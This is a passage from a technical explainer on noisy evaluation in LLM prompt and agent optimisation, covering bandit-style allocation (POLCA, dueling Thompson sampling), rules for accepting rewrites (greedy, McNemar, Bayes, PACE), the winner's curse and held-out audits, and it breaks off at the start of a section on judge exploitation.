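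With β = 0.1 and a budget of 640, a candidate A that has passed 66% of 50 runs has a bound of 66% + 3.6 points, or 69.6%. Candidate B has passed 62% of only 10 runs, so its bound is 62% + 8.0 points, or 70.0%, and the method runs B next. If B is still at 62% after 20 runs, its bound falls to 67.7% and A gets the next run. A candidate that falls behind after an unlucky start can thus get more runs later, which successive halving doesn't allow once it has dropped a candidate.

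The usual mathematical guarantees require a much larger bonus. For pass-or-fail scores, the version that Ren and colleagues analyse sets β to 1, which gives a candidate with 40 runs a bonus of 40 points, ten times the rewrite's true gain. With 16 candidates and 640 runs, the method would mostly run whichever candidate had the fewest runs so far, so it would divide the runs almost equally.

### POLCA

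The optimiser has a further problem that the gambler doesn't, because new candidates keep arriving. POLCA, which Ren and colleagues published in March 2026, handles this by keeping a record of every score that each accepted candidate has received. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random minibatch of tasks.
2. Take the candidates with the highest average scores from a priority queue, a list sorted by that average.
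3. Run them on the minibatch and add the new scores to their records.
4. Give a model the results for each of these candidates, along with a summary of earlier successes and failures, and ask for an improved version.
5. Discard any new version that closely resembles one already in the queue.
6. Run the remaining new versions on the same minibatch and add them to the queue.

Testing old and new versions on the same minibatch gives the benefit of a paired comparison within each round. Repeated runs correct lucky scores. If a mediocre candidate passes its first two tasks, its average of 100% puts it at the top of the queue, and POLCA keeps running it until the average falls.

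The method is slower to correct bad luck. In the customer-service experiment below, each candidate got two tasks per round. The company's rewrite would fail both about 13% of the time and enter the queue with an average of zero. It would then get more runs only if too few other candidates had better averages, because the experiments ranked by average score and gave no bonus for uncertainty. The published procedure also returns the candidate with the highest average, however few runs it has had, so a version written in the last round could win by passing two tasks. A team could avoid this by requiring a minimum number of runs.

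#### The filter

The model that proposes candidates may produce many versions of one idea, and measuring each separately would use up runs. POLCA therefore filters out near-duplicates. An embedding model converts each candidate into a list of numbers, and POLCA accepts a new candidate only if its list is further than a threshold, ε, from the list of every stored candidate.

In tests by Ren and colleagues, switching the filter off gave the worst results. A high threshold sped up the early search but lowered the final score. They also trained five small statistical models to predict a candidate's score from its embedding, so that similar candidates could share information. Choosing by these predictions did worse than choosing by the plain average. This suggests a risk in the filter too. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar performance, so the filter could reject a one-line edit that matters.

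#### What the proof assumes

Ren and colleagues prove that a simplified POLCA eventually concentrates its runs on near-optimal candidates. The simplified version selects one candidate at a time by UCB, not by its average. The proof also assumes that:

- scores lie between 0 and a maximum $B$, and their noise has a known limit σ;
- the filter keeps the number of stored candidates below some $N_\varepsilon$;
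- whenever a candidate is at least γ below the maximum, the proposing model has at least a fixed chance $\delta_0$ of writing a version more than γ better.

The expected number of selections of candidates that are still at least γ below the maximum is then at most of the order of

$$\log n \cdot \frac{B}{2\,\delta_0\,\gamma} \;+\; \log n \cdot 64\,N_\varepsilon \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\Big)^2.$$

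The first term covers the time needed to write good candidates, and the second covers the runs needed to recognise them. For pass-or-fail scores, 16 candidates and a γ of 4 points, the second term is 160,000 before it is multiplied by $\log n$. This is an upper limit, so a search may need fewer runs, but the limit is too high to be useful for a search with 640 runs.

The third assumption is also strong. It requires the model to keep finding four-point improvements until the pass rate reaches 96%, which is impossible if a tenth of the tasks can't be solved with the tools available. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. The proof also assumes that an improved version is available once the model proposes it, although the filter may discard it.

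#### Results on agents

The most relevant test used τ-bench, in which an agent uses tools to handle requests from simulated retail customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran the agent, and each run counted as a pass or a fail. The optimisers could add instructions to the agent's prompt and saw only the first 10 tasks. Ren and colleagues then ran each method's best prompt ten times on all 115 tasks:

| Prompt | 10 tasks used in the search | Other 105 tasks |
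|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 39.2% |
| GEPA | 55.7% | 41.7% |
| OpenEvolve | 37.3% | 42.2% |
| POLCA | 57.5% | 42.5% |

On the other 105 tasks, POLCA scored 3.3 points higher than the original prompt, but only 0.3 points higher than OpenEvolve and 0.8 points higher than GEPA. If the agent's results flipped as often as those in *WatchPoint*, run-to-run noise alone would give these differences a standard error of about one point. The table therefore doesn't show which optimiser writes the best prompt for new customers.

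The stronger evidence for POLCA comes from six repeated searches on the first 10 tasks, in which its prompts improved faster and ended with higher scores than those from GEPA and OpenEvolve. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. GEPA and OpenEvolve scored each prompt on the ten tasks once and never updated the score, so one lucky pass permanently added ten points. But the main comparison counts steps, and one step can include ten simultaneous runs, so it measures waiting time and favours a method that works in parallel. If total runs are counted instead, POLCA can fall behind sequential methods early in a search.

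On HotpotQA, the methods optimised a question-answering prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. POLCA again finished ahead of GEPA and OpenEvolve, on average over three searches. The final scores came from the same 100 questions that the optimisers had used, so they show how fast each method searches but not how well its prompt would work on new questions.

POLCA also led on a task without noise, translating Python programs into Lean 4, a language for formal proofs. The score was whether the translation compiled. With 50 attempts per program, POLCA succeeded on 95.2% of programs, OpenEvolve on 73.8% and GEPA on 69.5%. Repeated measurement can't explain this lead, which probably comes from POLCA's summary of past attempts and its several parallel starting points. These may also account for part of its lead on τ-bench.

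### Choosing which candidates should duel

When the judge compares pairs of outputs, the runs have to be divided among pairs of candidates, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of candidates. Twenty prompts form 190 pairs and fifty form 1,225. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a "dueling bandit" problem, in which each trial compares two candidates. It looks for the prompt that beats the most opponents, where beating an opponent means winning more than half of the comparisons against it.

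Their optimiser uses Thompson sampling, which draws plausible win rates at random, given the results so far, and uses them to choose prompts. If prompt A has won $W$ comparisons with prompt B and lost $L$, the method models A's true win rate against B as a Beta$(W+1, L+1)$ distribution. After A wins 7 of 10 comparisons, a random draw from this distribution is below 50% about 11% of the time. After 70 wins in 100, this almost never happens. A prompt that is behind therefore still gets occasional chances while there are few results, but loses them as evidence against it accumulates.

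Each round has three steps:

1. For each prompt, count the opponents it could still plausibly beat, and keep the prompts with the highest count. Draw a random win rate for each of their pairings, and pick the prompt that wins the most pairings in the draw.
2. Ignore the opponents that this prompt clearly beats. Draw a new win rate for each of the others, and pick the one with the best chance of beating it.
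3. Run both prompts on the same small batch of tasks, have the judge compare the outputs in random order, and record the results.

At intervals, a model rewrites the leading prompts, and the rewrites replace the weakest ones.

Wu and colleagues compared ways of allocating the duels on four kinds of search-engine question, starting from 50 prompts. After 15 rounds, the leading prompts scored between 4.11 and 4.61 on a five-point scale with Thompson sampling, and between 4.00 and 4.48 with random pairing. The differences are small, but on three of the four kinds, Thompson sampling needed only 5 rounds to roughly match random pairing's final score. Two UCB-style methods did worse than Thompson sampling throughout, and on one kind of question they ended below random pairing. Wu and colleagues suggest that, when duels are limited, such methods use too many of them to separate nearly tied prompts.

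#### A weak judge, a stronger judge and an oracle

Efficient allocation doesn't help much if the verdicts are wrong. Wu and colleagues ran the search on fixed pools of 20 prompts with known accuracy, using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. They repeated it with an oracle that always declared the more accurate prompt the winner. The table also shows how often Llama and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the correct answer when two prompts gave different ones:

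| Task | Llama correct | Claude correct | Rank of the prompt found with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a shape from drawing commands | 59% | 87% | 6th to 8th |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 89% | 98% | 2nd |
| Working out who is lying | 85% | 99% | 2nd or 3rd |

With the oracle, the search found the best prompt by the fourth round. No real judge could match this, because the worse prompt would win some duels on particular tasks even if the judge made no mistakes.

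On the shape task, Llama's choice ranked between 6th and 8th from round to round, so more duels weren't helping. This may be partly because the judge compared the prompts' reasoning when two prompts gave the same answer, and on this task it often preferred the reasoning of the less accurate prompt. Giving those verdicts less weight often made progress steadier. With Llama, the search finished five points behind SPO, a simpler method that compares two prompts on three examples and keeps the winner. The search found better shape prompts than SPO when Claude replaced Llama.

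These experiments counted judge calls, but an agent's runs usually cost more than the verdicts. If the company runs 16 candidates on the same 40 tasks and saves the outputs, it can compare all 120 pairs on every task (4,800 comparisons) without another run. Choosing duels carefully then saves only judging costs. It also saves runs if the company runs a candidate only when the method selects it for a duel.

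#### Optimism in the search, caution in the choice

A candidate can be worth exploring further without being the best final choice, so *UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses different rules for the two decisions. Its search forms a tree in which each new prompt is an edit of its parent, and the judge compares the two in both orders. The search uses an upper bound on quality to choose which branch to extend. Once the search ends, *UPA* estimates each prompt's quality by adding up the improvements along its branch, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The uncertainty grows with each edit, so a prompt ten edits deep needs stronger evidence than one two edits deep. The few prompts with the highest resulting scores then play a tournament on a common set of tasks. In a POLCA search, the same approach would prevent a candidate added late from winning because of two lucky passes.

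### Does keeping the best prompt prevent regression?

SAGE (Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) spends far more runs on each candidate. Each round, it proposes three prompts and runs each on the entire training set of 90 to 1,000 tasks. It then keeps the highest scorer among the three new prompts and the current one, which, according to the paper, "ensures the prompt never regresses".

When scores are exact, the claim is true and the rule of editing the best version so far is valuable. Ren and colleagues compare it with always editing the latest version, even if that version is worse. If a search needs five improvements and each proposal has a 20% chance of being one, editing the best version takes 25 proposals on average. Editing the latest version takes about 3,900 on average in the worst case they consider, where any failure sends the search back to the beginning.

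When scores are noisy, the rule keeps the measured score from falling, but the true pass rate can still drop. Suppose the company's incumbent has a true pass rate of 60% and three new prompts each have one of 58%. If the company tests all four on the same 100 tasks, at least one of the new prompts will outscore the incumbent about half the time, and the company will adopt a worse prompt.

A lucky score can also stop progress. If the company stores the winner's score and never tests the winner again, every later candidate has to beat a score inflated by luck. A prompt with a true pass rate of 58% that scored 65% will usually beat one with a true pass rate of 62%. Rerunning the current winner alongside each new group of candidates removes this advantage, although it uses a quarter of the runs when there are three new candidates.

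Zhu and colleagues' results include an example of regression. They used the same rule with two simpler ways of proposing prompts, random rewriting and a genetic algorithm that combines earlier prompts. On AppWorld, where an agent carries out errands in simulated phone apps, the genetic algorithm's training score kept rising in later rounds while its score on 57 separate validation tasks fell sharply. Noise may have caused this, but the prompts may also have become too specialised for the 90 training tasks. Zhu and colleagues guarded against both by returning the prompt with the best validation score from any round.

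In SAGE, unlike in the two simpler methods, agents write code to count and diagnose failures before they propose a fix. SAGE's test scores were 86.5% on financial formulas, against 85.5% for both simpler methods; 76.5% on labelling financial terms, against 77.5% and 76.2%; and 79.2% on AppWorld, against 78.0% and 79.8%. These gaps are too small to rank the methods, given test sets of 168 to 441 tasks and three searches per method.

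Zhu and colleagues also used SAGE on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. In each of eight cycles, they tested up to three new prompts against the incumbent on live users for about two days, and measured how many users returned the next day. They measured the incumbent again in each cycle, so a lucky result in an earlier cycle gave it no advantage. Seven cycles produced a new winner, but only two of the winners had at least a 95% probability of being better than the incumbent, and one had a 63% probability.

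Adopting a prompt on such odds can be reasonable when switching takes little effort, because the expected change is positive even though some switches will make the product worse. However, the measured gains overstate progress. Multiplied together, they come to a 29.4% increase in next-day returns, which Zhu and colleagues reduce to 13.2% after correcting for the selection of lucky results.

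## Why does the winning candidate look better than it is, and when should it be kept?

The highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck, an effect called the winner's curse. Zhu and colleagues more than halved their estimate of the chatbot's improvement to correct for it. The expected size of the effect depends on the number of candidates, the noise in their scores and the true differences between them.

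### Where the luck comes from

Hu and Tang split each measured gain into three parts. Suppose a team tests $k$ rewrites and the incumbent on the same fresh tasks. The measured gain of rewrite $j$ is then

$$\hat\Delta_j = \Delta_j + c + \eta_j.$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is rewrite $j$'s true gain over the incumbent. The error $c$ is the same for all rewrites. For example, if the incumbent happens to do badly on these tasks, every rewrite looks better by the same amount. The error $\eta_j$ is specific to rewrite $j$. Across rewrites, the true gains have standard deviation $\tau$ and the specific errors $e_\eta$.

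The shared error can't affect which rewrite wins, and on fresh tasks it averages zero. The winner's lead over the average rewrite therefore comes from the other two parts. If both are normally distributed, the expected measured lead is

$$\sqrt{\tau^2 + e_\eta^2}\;M_k \;=\; \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + e_\eta^2}}\,M_k \;+\; \frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + e_\eta^2}}\,M_k,$$

where $M_k$ is again the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The first term on the right is real and the second is luck.

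Suppose the invented company tests eight rewrites on 100 tasks, and all are exactly as good as the current instruction. Each rewrite's result differs from the current instruction's on 20% of tasks, so its measured gain has a variance of 0.20/100, or 0.002. If half of that variance is specific to each rewrite, $e_\eta$ is the square root of 0.001, or 3.2 points. With $M_8 = 1.42$, the top-scoring rewrite appears to gain about 1.42 × 3.2, or 4.5 points.

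The company would probably adopt it. All nine versions are equally good, so the incumbent scores highest only one time in nine. The other 89% of the time, some rewrite beats it, and the adopted rewrite appears to gain 5.3 points on average.

The apparent gain grows slowly with the number of rewrites and shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. With the same assumptions, the best of several useless rewrites appears to gain:

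| Tasks | 4 rewrites | 8 rewrites | 64 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.1 points | 11.3 points | 18.5 points |
| 100 | 3.3 points | 4.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 256 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 4.6 points |

If the eight rewrites differ in quality, with a τ of 4 points, the winner's measured lead on 100 tasks is 7.3 points, of which 4.5 are real and 2.8 are luck. Choosing the top scorer is then worthwhile, even though its score is too high.

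The problem is more serious because real rewrites are often worse than the incumbent. In exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 extra tasks. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on their incumbent, depending on the model and task. A harmful rewrite is adopted only if noise makes it look better than the incumbent. If a single rewrite is truly 4.5 points worse and the standard error of its measured gain is also 4.5 points, it will show a gain 16% of the time, and that measured gain will then be 6.9 points too high on average.

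Hu and Tang used the same runs to check the formula. With 16 selection tasks, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other rewrites was real. The formula's prediction of this share was off by about six percentage points on average across nine settings and several sizes of selection set. Specific errors made up 44% to 60% of the error variance, so the company's figure of one half is realistic.

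### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study whose design and hypotheses they fixed before the first run. They did not finish the analysis script until 16 of the 336 runs had ended. In the main part, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters solved the tasks and rewrote their own instructions. The tasks came from TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank enquiries into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

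Each search started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." It ran for 20 rounds, with up to four rewrites per round, and used the same selection set in every round. Under greedy acceptance, the software adopted the best rewrite whenever it showed any gain. Hu and Tang repeated each search with eight random seeds, which also changed the selection tasks. The proposing model received failures from a separate pool of 256 tasks, so the size of the selection set affected only the measurement.

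They scored the final instruction on 600 held-out tasks, which the search had never used. Inflation is the score on the selection set minus the score on the held-out set. For greedy acceptance, the averages were:

| Model and tasks | Real gain, 16 selection tasks | Inflation, 16 | Real gain, 256 selection tasks | Inflation, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
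| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 selection tasks, final scores were 13 to 20 points too high. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the search while true accuracy fell slightly. With 256 tasks, final scores were 1 to 5 points too high. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058).

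The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but it required sixteen times as much evaluation and made no significant difference on GSM8K. A later check found 12 TREC questions whose text appeared in both the held-out set and the pool the searches drew tasks from, but removing them did not change the conclusions.

These tasks all had reference answers that a script could check, and no agent used tools or worked through several steps. An agent's run-to-run variation would add more error specific to each candidate. According to the formula, this would make the winner's curse larger if the spread of the rewrites' true gains stayed the same.

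### GEPA, MIPROv2 and other searches

Hu and Tang also measured the two published optimisers, with five seeds each. Qwen3.5-4B solved the tasks and a model with 27 billion parameters wrote the instructions. GEPA had 1,000 scored runs and MIPROv2 had 24 trials. The table compares the gain on the selection set with the gain on the same 600 held-out tasks:

| Optimiser and tasks | Measured, 16 selection tasks | Real, 16 | Measured, 256 selection tasks | Real, 256 |
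|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's measured gain on TREC with 16 tasks overstates its real gain by 19.6 points. The final program's inflated score accounts for 14.1 of those points. The other 5.5 come from the starting program, which happened to score below its true level on the selection tasks.

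GEPA's real gains hardly depended on the size of the selection set. With 16 tasks, GEPA could generate about 40 new instructions before its budget ran out, but only three to five with 256. The extra search seems to have made up for the worse measurements. A 16-task selection set can therefore be reasonable for searching, but its scores measure progress poorly. MIPROv2, by contrast, chose from nearly the same instructions with either set, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain.

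Teams with an established agent usually start from a good instruction, so they have less to gain. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best program with 16 selection tasks, the measured further gain was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

Other searches also lost part of their measured gain on unused tasks, though the share varied. In one set of runs on a sentiment benchmark, *SPLICE* (2026), which evolves prompts, gained 5.9 points on its selection tasks but only 0.1 on the test set. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained 7.9 points on average during optimisation and 5.2 on test questions. Selection still helped somewhat in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), where the chosen prompt typically scored 1.7 points above the average candidate on unused tasks.

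A tie on a small set can also hide a real difference. Two prompts in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but they differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out examples.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) is closer to the company's problem because it optimised a research agent using a noisy judge. The search used 24 tasks. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, the best prompt scored 0.781 and the original 0.702. The gain was smaller than on the 24 search tasks, which the paper attributes to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. Both sets used the same scoring, so the held-out tasks could not reveal any mistakes that the judge makes repeatedly.

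### Why reusing the selection set changes the problem

The derivation assumes fresh tasks in every round. Most optimisers reuse one selection set because new tasks are expensive, so the shared error no longer averages zero. Every later rewrite then has to beat an incumbent whose score is probably inflated because it was selected on the same tasks.

Rerunning the incumbent alongside new candidates corrects a lucky stored score, but the incumbent still has an advantage because the tasks suit it. This advantage may be smaller against a rewrite that closely resembles the incumbent, since the same tasks may suit both.

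Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. Their results are consistent with it but don't prove it. In the main study with 16 selection tasks, adoptions in the first round overstated the gain by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly as the model predicted. Rewrites that replaced an incumbent chosen on the same tasks overstated it by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh tasks. Each adoption still added some luck, so inflation built up over the search and, by rounds 11 to 20, was 13.6 points above the starting instruction's own offset.

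The search did worse with new tasks in every round than with reused tasks in the one exploratory setting where Hu and Tang tried this remedy. With 64 fresh TREC tasks per round, three searches adopted 33 rewrites, 39% of them harmful. With reused tasks, they adopted 16, and 25% were harmful. The real gain was 14.4 points with fresh tasks and 21.3 with reused ones. A lucky incumbent is harder to replace when tasks are reused, which may protect a search when most proposals are harmful. This evidence is weak, because the searches with fresh tasks also had fewer valid rewrites per round.

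### Rules for adopting a rewrite

Greedy acceptance is the usual rule, and its main weakness is how often it adopts useless rewrites. Stricter rules ask for more evidence.

McNemar's test uses only the tasks where the two versions give different results. If neither version is better, the rewrite is as likely to win each of these tasks as to lose it. With 12 wins and 8 losses, the rewrite fails a 5% test, because 20 tosses of a fair coin give at least 12 heads 25% of the time. It would need 15 wins and 5 losses to pass, a measured gain of ten points on 100 tasks. *A Statistical Acceptance Gate for Self-Evolving Agents* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar paired test, with an extra penalty for changes that make the agent fail tasks it already solves.

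Select-then-confirm divides the selection set in two. The team picks the best rewrite on one half and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other. With the company's eight useless rewrites, this would cut the chance of a false adoption from 89% to a little under half. However, each comparison is less precise because it uses only half the set.

A Bayes threshold takes into account how good rewrites usually are. Let $m$ be the average true gain of the rewrites that the proposing model writes and $e$ the standard error of a measured gain. For a single rewrite, the expected true gain is

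$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + e^2}\,(\hat\Delta - m),$$

which is positive when the measured gain exceeds $-m\,e^2/\tau^2$. Suppose rewrites make the agent two points worse on average and τ is 4 points. With 100 tasks and a standard error of 4.5 points, the company should adopt a rewrite only if its measured gain is above 2.5 points. With 16 tasks, the threshold rises to almost 16 points. If rewrites neither help nor harm on average, the threshold is zero, so greedy acceptance is the best rule for a single decision.

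Estimating $m$ and τ is difficult. Hu and Tang estimated them from pilot runs in which they scored every rewrite on a large extra set, which most teams could not afford.

### PACE and its betting test

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a betting test for comparing the current and rewritten versions of an agent that edits itself. The software starts with an imaginary balance of 1. On each task where the versions disagree, it bets half of its balance that the rewrite will win. A win multiplies the balance by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The software adopts the rewrite as soon as the balance reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

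If the rewrite is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected stake never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the team looks at the results, so the software can stop early when the evidence is clear. With McNemar's test, the team has to fix the number of tasks in advance, because repeated checks raise the error rate.

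Eight straight wins raise the stake from 1 to 25.6, which is enough for adoption, but 12 wins and 8 losses would leave it at only about 0.5. Betting half the stake each time is too much for a modest improvement, because the stake then tends to grow only if the rewrite wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. The company's four-point rewrite wins 60%, so PACE's published setting would adopt it less than half the time, even with unlimited tasks. With bets of a fifth, PACE would eventually adopt it, after about 750 tasks on average.

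#### Why the guarantees fail in a search

The error rates of McNemar's test and PACE apply to one rewrite, chosen beforehand and tested on fresh tasks. An optimiser usually breaks both conditions. If the company picks the best of its eight useless rewrites and tests it at the 5% level on the same 100 tasks, it passes about 22% of the time. If the company reuses the tasks in later rounds, the incumbent, and sometimes the wording of the rewrites, already depends on earlier results from those tasks.

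ZayxShawn acknowledges part of this. PACE tests one rewrite per round, so it doesn't have to pick the best of several first, but it does reuse its tasks. Its guarantee covers each decision separately, so even if every test were valid, 100 useless rewrites could produce up to five false adoptions on average.

### Single decisions and whole searches

Hu and Tang first compared the rules on isolated decisions with 16 fresh tasks. On average, a greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayes rule raised it by 0.28, McNemar's test and select-then-confirm by 0.06 each, and PACE by 0.02. The Bayes rule did best mainly because it adopted rewrites only 8% of the time instead of 44%. More than half of the rewrites it adopted were harmful.

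These advantages disappeared in the pre-registered study, where the rules had to work through 20 rounds on reused tasks. With 16 selection tasks, the average real gains in points were:

| Model and tasks | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | +6.3 | +15.8 | +12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | +1.8 | +7.6 | +11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
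| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −4.3 |

No rule beat greedy acceptance overall. Over 32 pairs of searches, the Bayes rule ended 2.1 points behind it and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison with the Bayes rule had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 3.2 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. This part of the study did not include PACE. Hu and Tang tried a related betting test in exploratory searches with 16 tasks, and it never adopted a candidate.

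One likely reason is that the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helps a lot on TREC, but 16 tasks rarely provide enough evidence to pass a strict test. Reusing tasks also makes greedy acceptance stricter after the first few rounds, so a better acceptance rule has less room to improve on it.

Results from Melcer and colleagues suggest that having several prompts to choose from may matter more than rejecting bad ones. They compared always accepting a new prompt with accepting it only if it improved the validation score. This check made no significant difference when the software wrote one new prompt at a time, but accuracy improved significantly when it wrote five and considered the best.

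#### Where PACE did better

ZayxShawn reached a more favourable conclusion in tests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The selection set had 40 tasks, and a separate set of 120 tasks showed whether each adopted edit had helped.

In one experiment on GSM8K, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available. Greedy acceptance adopted about three edits per search, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the separate set. PACE adopted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points on average, compared with 54 for greedy acceptance. But the greedy results varied widely across only five seeds, and ZayxShawn doesn't treat the difference in averages as established. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as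 PACE.

In a second experiment, the models sampled their answers at random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 edits per search, and 72% to 100% of them failed to help on the separate set. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE adopted fewer than one edit per search on average, and its scores stayed level.

These results are good evidence that greedy acceptance makes many pointless changes. Its effect on quality is less clear, because an edit that changed nothing also counted as a failure. In the second experiment, greedy acceptance adopted 13 edits per search with the 3-billion-parameter model. All of them counted as failures, yet quality was the same at the end as at the start. The planted fault was also unusually easy to detect. When ZayxShawn made it milder, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18. Greedy searches also lost accuracy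 in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, but not in the pre-registered study.

The two papers tested different situations. Rejecting almost every rewrite works well when there is no improvement to find, as in ZayxShawn's second experiment. It worked badly on TREC, where early rewrites brought large gains. The company could reasonably accept small measured gains while it is improving a rough first instruction, and ask for stronger evidence once most new rewrites make things worse. It should also ask for stronger evidence if each change requires staff training or a safety review, since a mistaken adoption would waste that work even if quality stayed the same.

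### Choosing a winner and estimating its value

A team can pick the right candidate and still be badly wrong about how good it is. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate the problem of choosing the best option from that of estimating its value in randomised experiments. Regret is the difference between the true value of the best option and that of the chosen one. The company's eight rewrites are all useless, so regret is zero whichever one it picks, but none of the apparent 4.5-point gain is real.

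In their simulations, choosing the option with the highest average gave the lowest regret whenever the options differed, but that average was a poor estimate of the winner's value when the options were close. Cross-fitting gave a better estimate in those cases. It chooses a winner on one part of the data and measures it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. Such corrections usually make the estimate more variable, so they can leave a team less sure whether the winner beats the existing version.

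Another approach is to keep the estimate and widen the interval around it. If the best of eight rewrites shows a gain of 4.5 points with a standard error of 4.5, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about −4 to +13. An interval built to cover all eight rewrites at once runs from about −8 to +17 for the winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) narrows such intervals by concentrating on candidates that had a realistic chance of winning. When one candidate is far ahead, its interval is close to the ordinary one. The method allows for candidates whose errors are related, but its guarantee covers only one choice among candidates fixed in advance, not a search that writes new candidates in response to earlier scores.

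*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method that takes a fixed shortlist of candidates from a finished search and a pool of tasks that the search didn't use. SIREN splits the pool in half, gives each candidate a weight based on its score on one half, and uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. This estimates, with an interval, how well choosing from the shortlist by those weights would do on new tasks. Because the shortlist is fixed, the method doesn't cover how much the result would vary if the team ran the search again.

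The tests of SIREN used mathematics and law questions, 11 open models and two ways of searching for prompts. The highest score on the shortlist was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference calculated with SIREN's own weights, while SIREN's average error against that reference was at most 0.2 points.

Most of that difference arises because the two methods estimate different things. With the published setting, a candidate that scores five points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight, so SIREN's estimate is close to an average over the shortlist. A team that deploys the top candidate can expect to do better than that average. When Zhang and colleagues compared each estimate with its own target on fresh tasks, the average errors were almost equal: 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. The highest score was probably so accurate because it also came from tasks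 that the search had not used.

### Auditing the gain on unused tasks

The simplest correction is to set aside some tasks before the search and score the original and final instructions on them at the end. Hu and Tang tested this on 151 searches with 16 selection tasks, using other held-out tasks to determine the real gain. The average error in the table shows whether an estimate is too high or too low overall, and the typical error (the root mean square) also includes random variation:

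| Estimate of the gain | Extra runs | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection set | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Selection score, reduced with the formula | 0 | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| Audit on 16 tasks | 32 | 0.0 points | 10.7 points |
| Audit on 64 tasks | 128 | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Audit on 128 tasks | 256 | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

The formula in the second row estimates how much of each winner's lead was luck, using only records from the search. It removes most of the average error, but under greedy acceptance the estimates were still up to 8.5 points too low in one setting and 5.8 too high in another. It can't remove the error that all rewrites share, which builds up when a search reuses its tasks.

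A 64-task audit added 10% to the cost of these searches and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. It would cost the company $64. The average real gain was only 6.2 points, so the audit would still leave considerable doubt about the result of a typical search. If the original and final instructions disagree on 20% of tasks, reducing the standard error to two points takes about 500 audit tasks and costs $500.

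An audit is unbiased only if its results don't influence the choice of candidate. If the company audits five finalists and keeps the best, the winner's curse again biases the winning score upward. If it keeps searching and auditing on the same tasks until the score is high enough, those tasks become a second selection set. The company then needs new tasks for an unbiased estimate.

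## How does optimisation come to exploit the judge?

An audit on unused tasks removes luck from a measured gain, but the judge's mistakes remain if the same judge scores the audit. Suppose the invented company's search shows a 12-point gain on the selection set. On fresh tasks, the same judge measures a 7-point gain. Support managers then grade those replies without knowing which version wrote them and find a 1-point gain. Leaving sampling error aside, luck accounts for 5 of the 12 points, judge exploitation for 6 and better work for 1.

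In the earlier notation, the clearest sign of exploitation is an edit from θ to θ′ for which

$$\mu(\theta') > \mu(\theta) \quad \text{while} \quad J(\theta') \le J(\theta).$$

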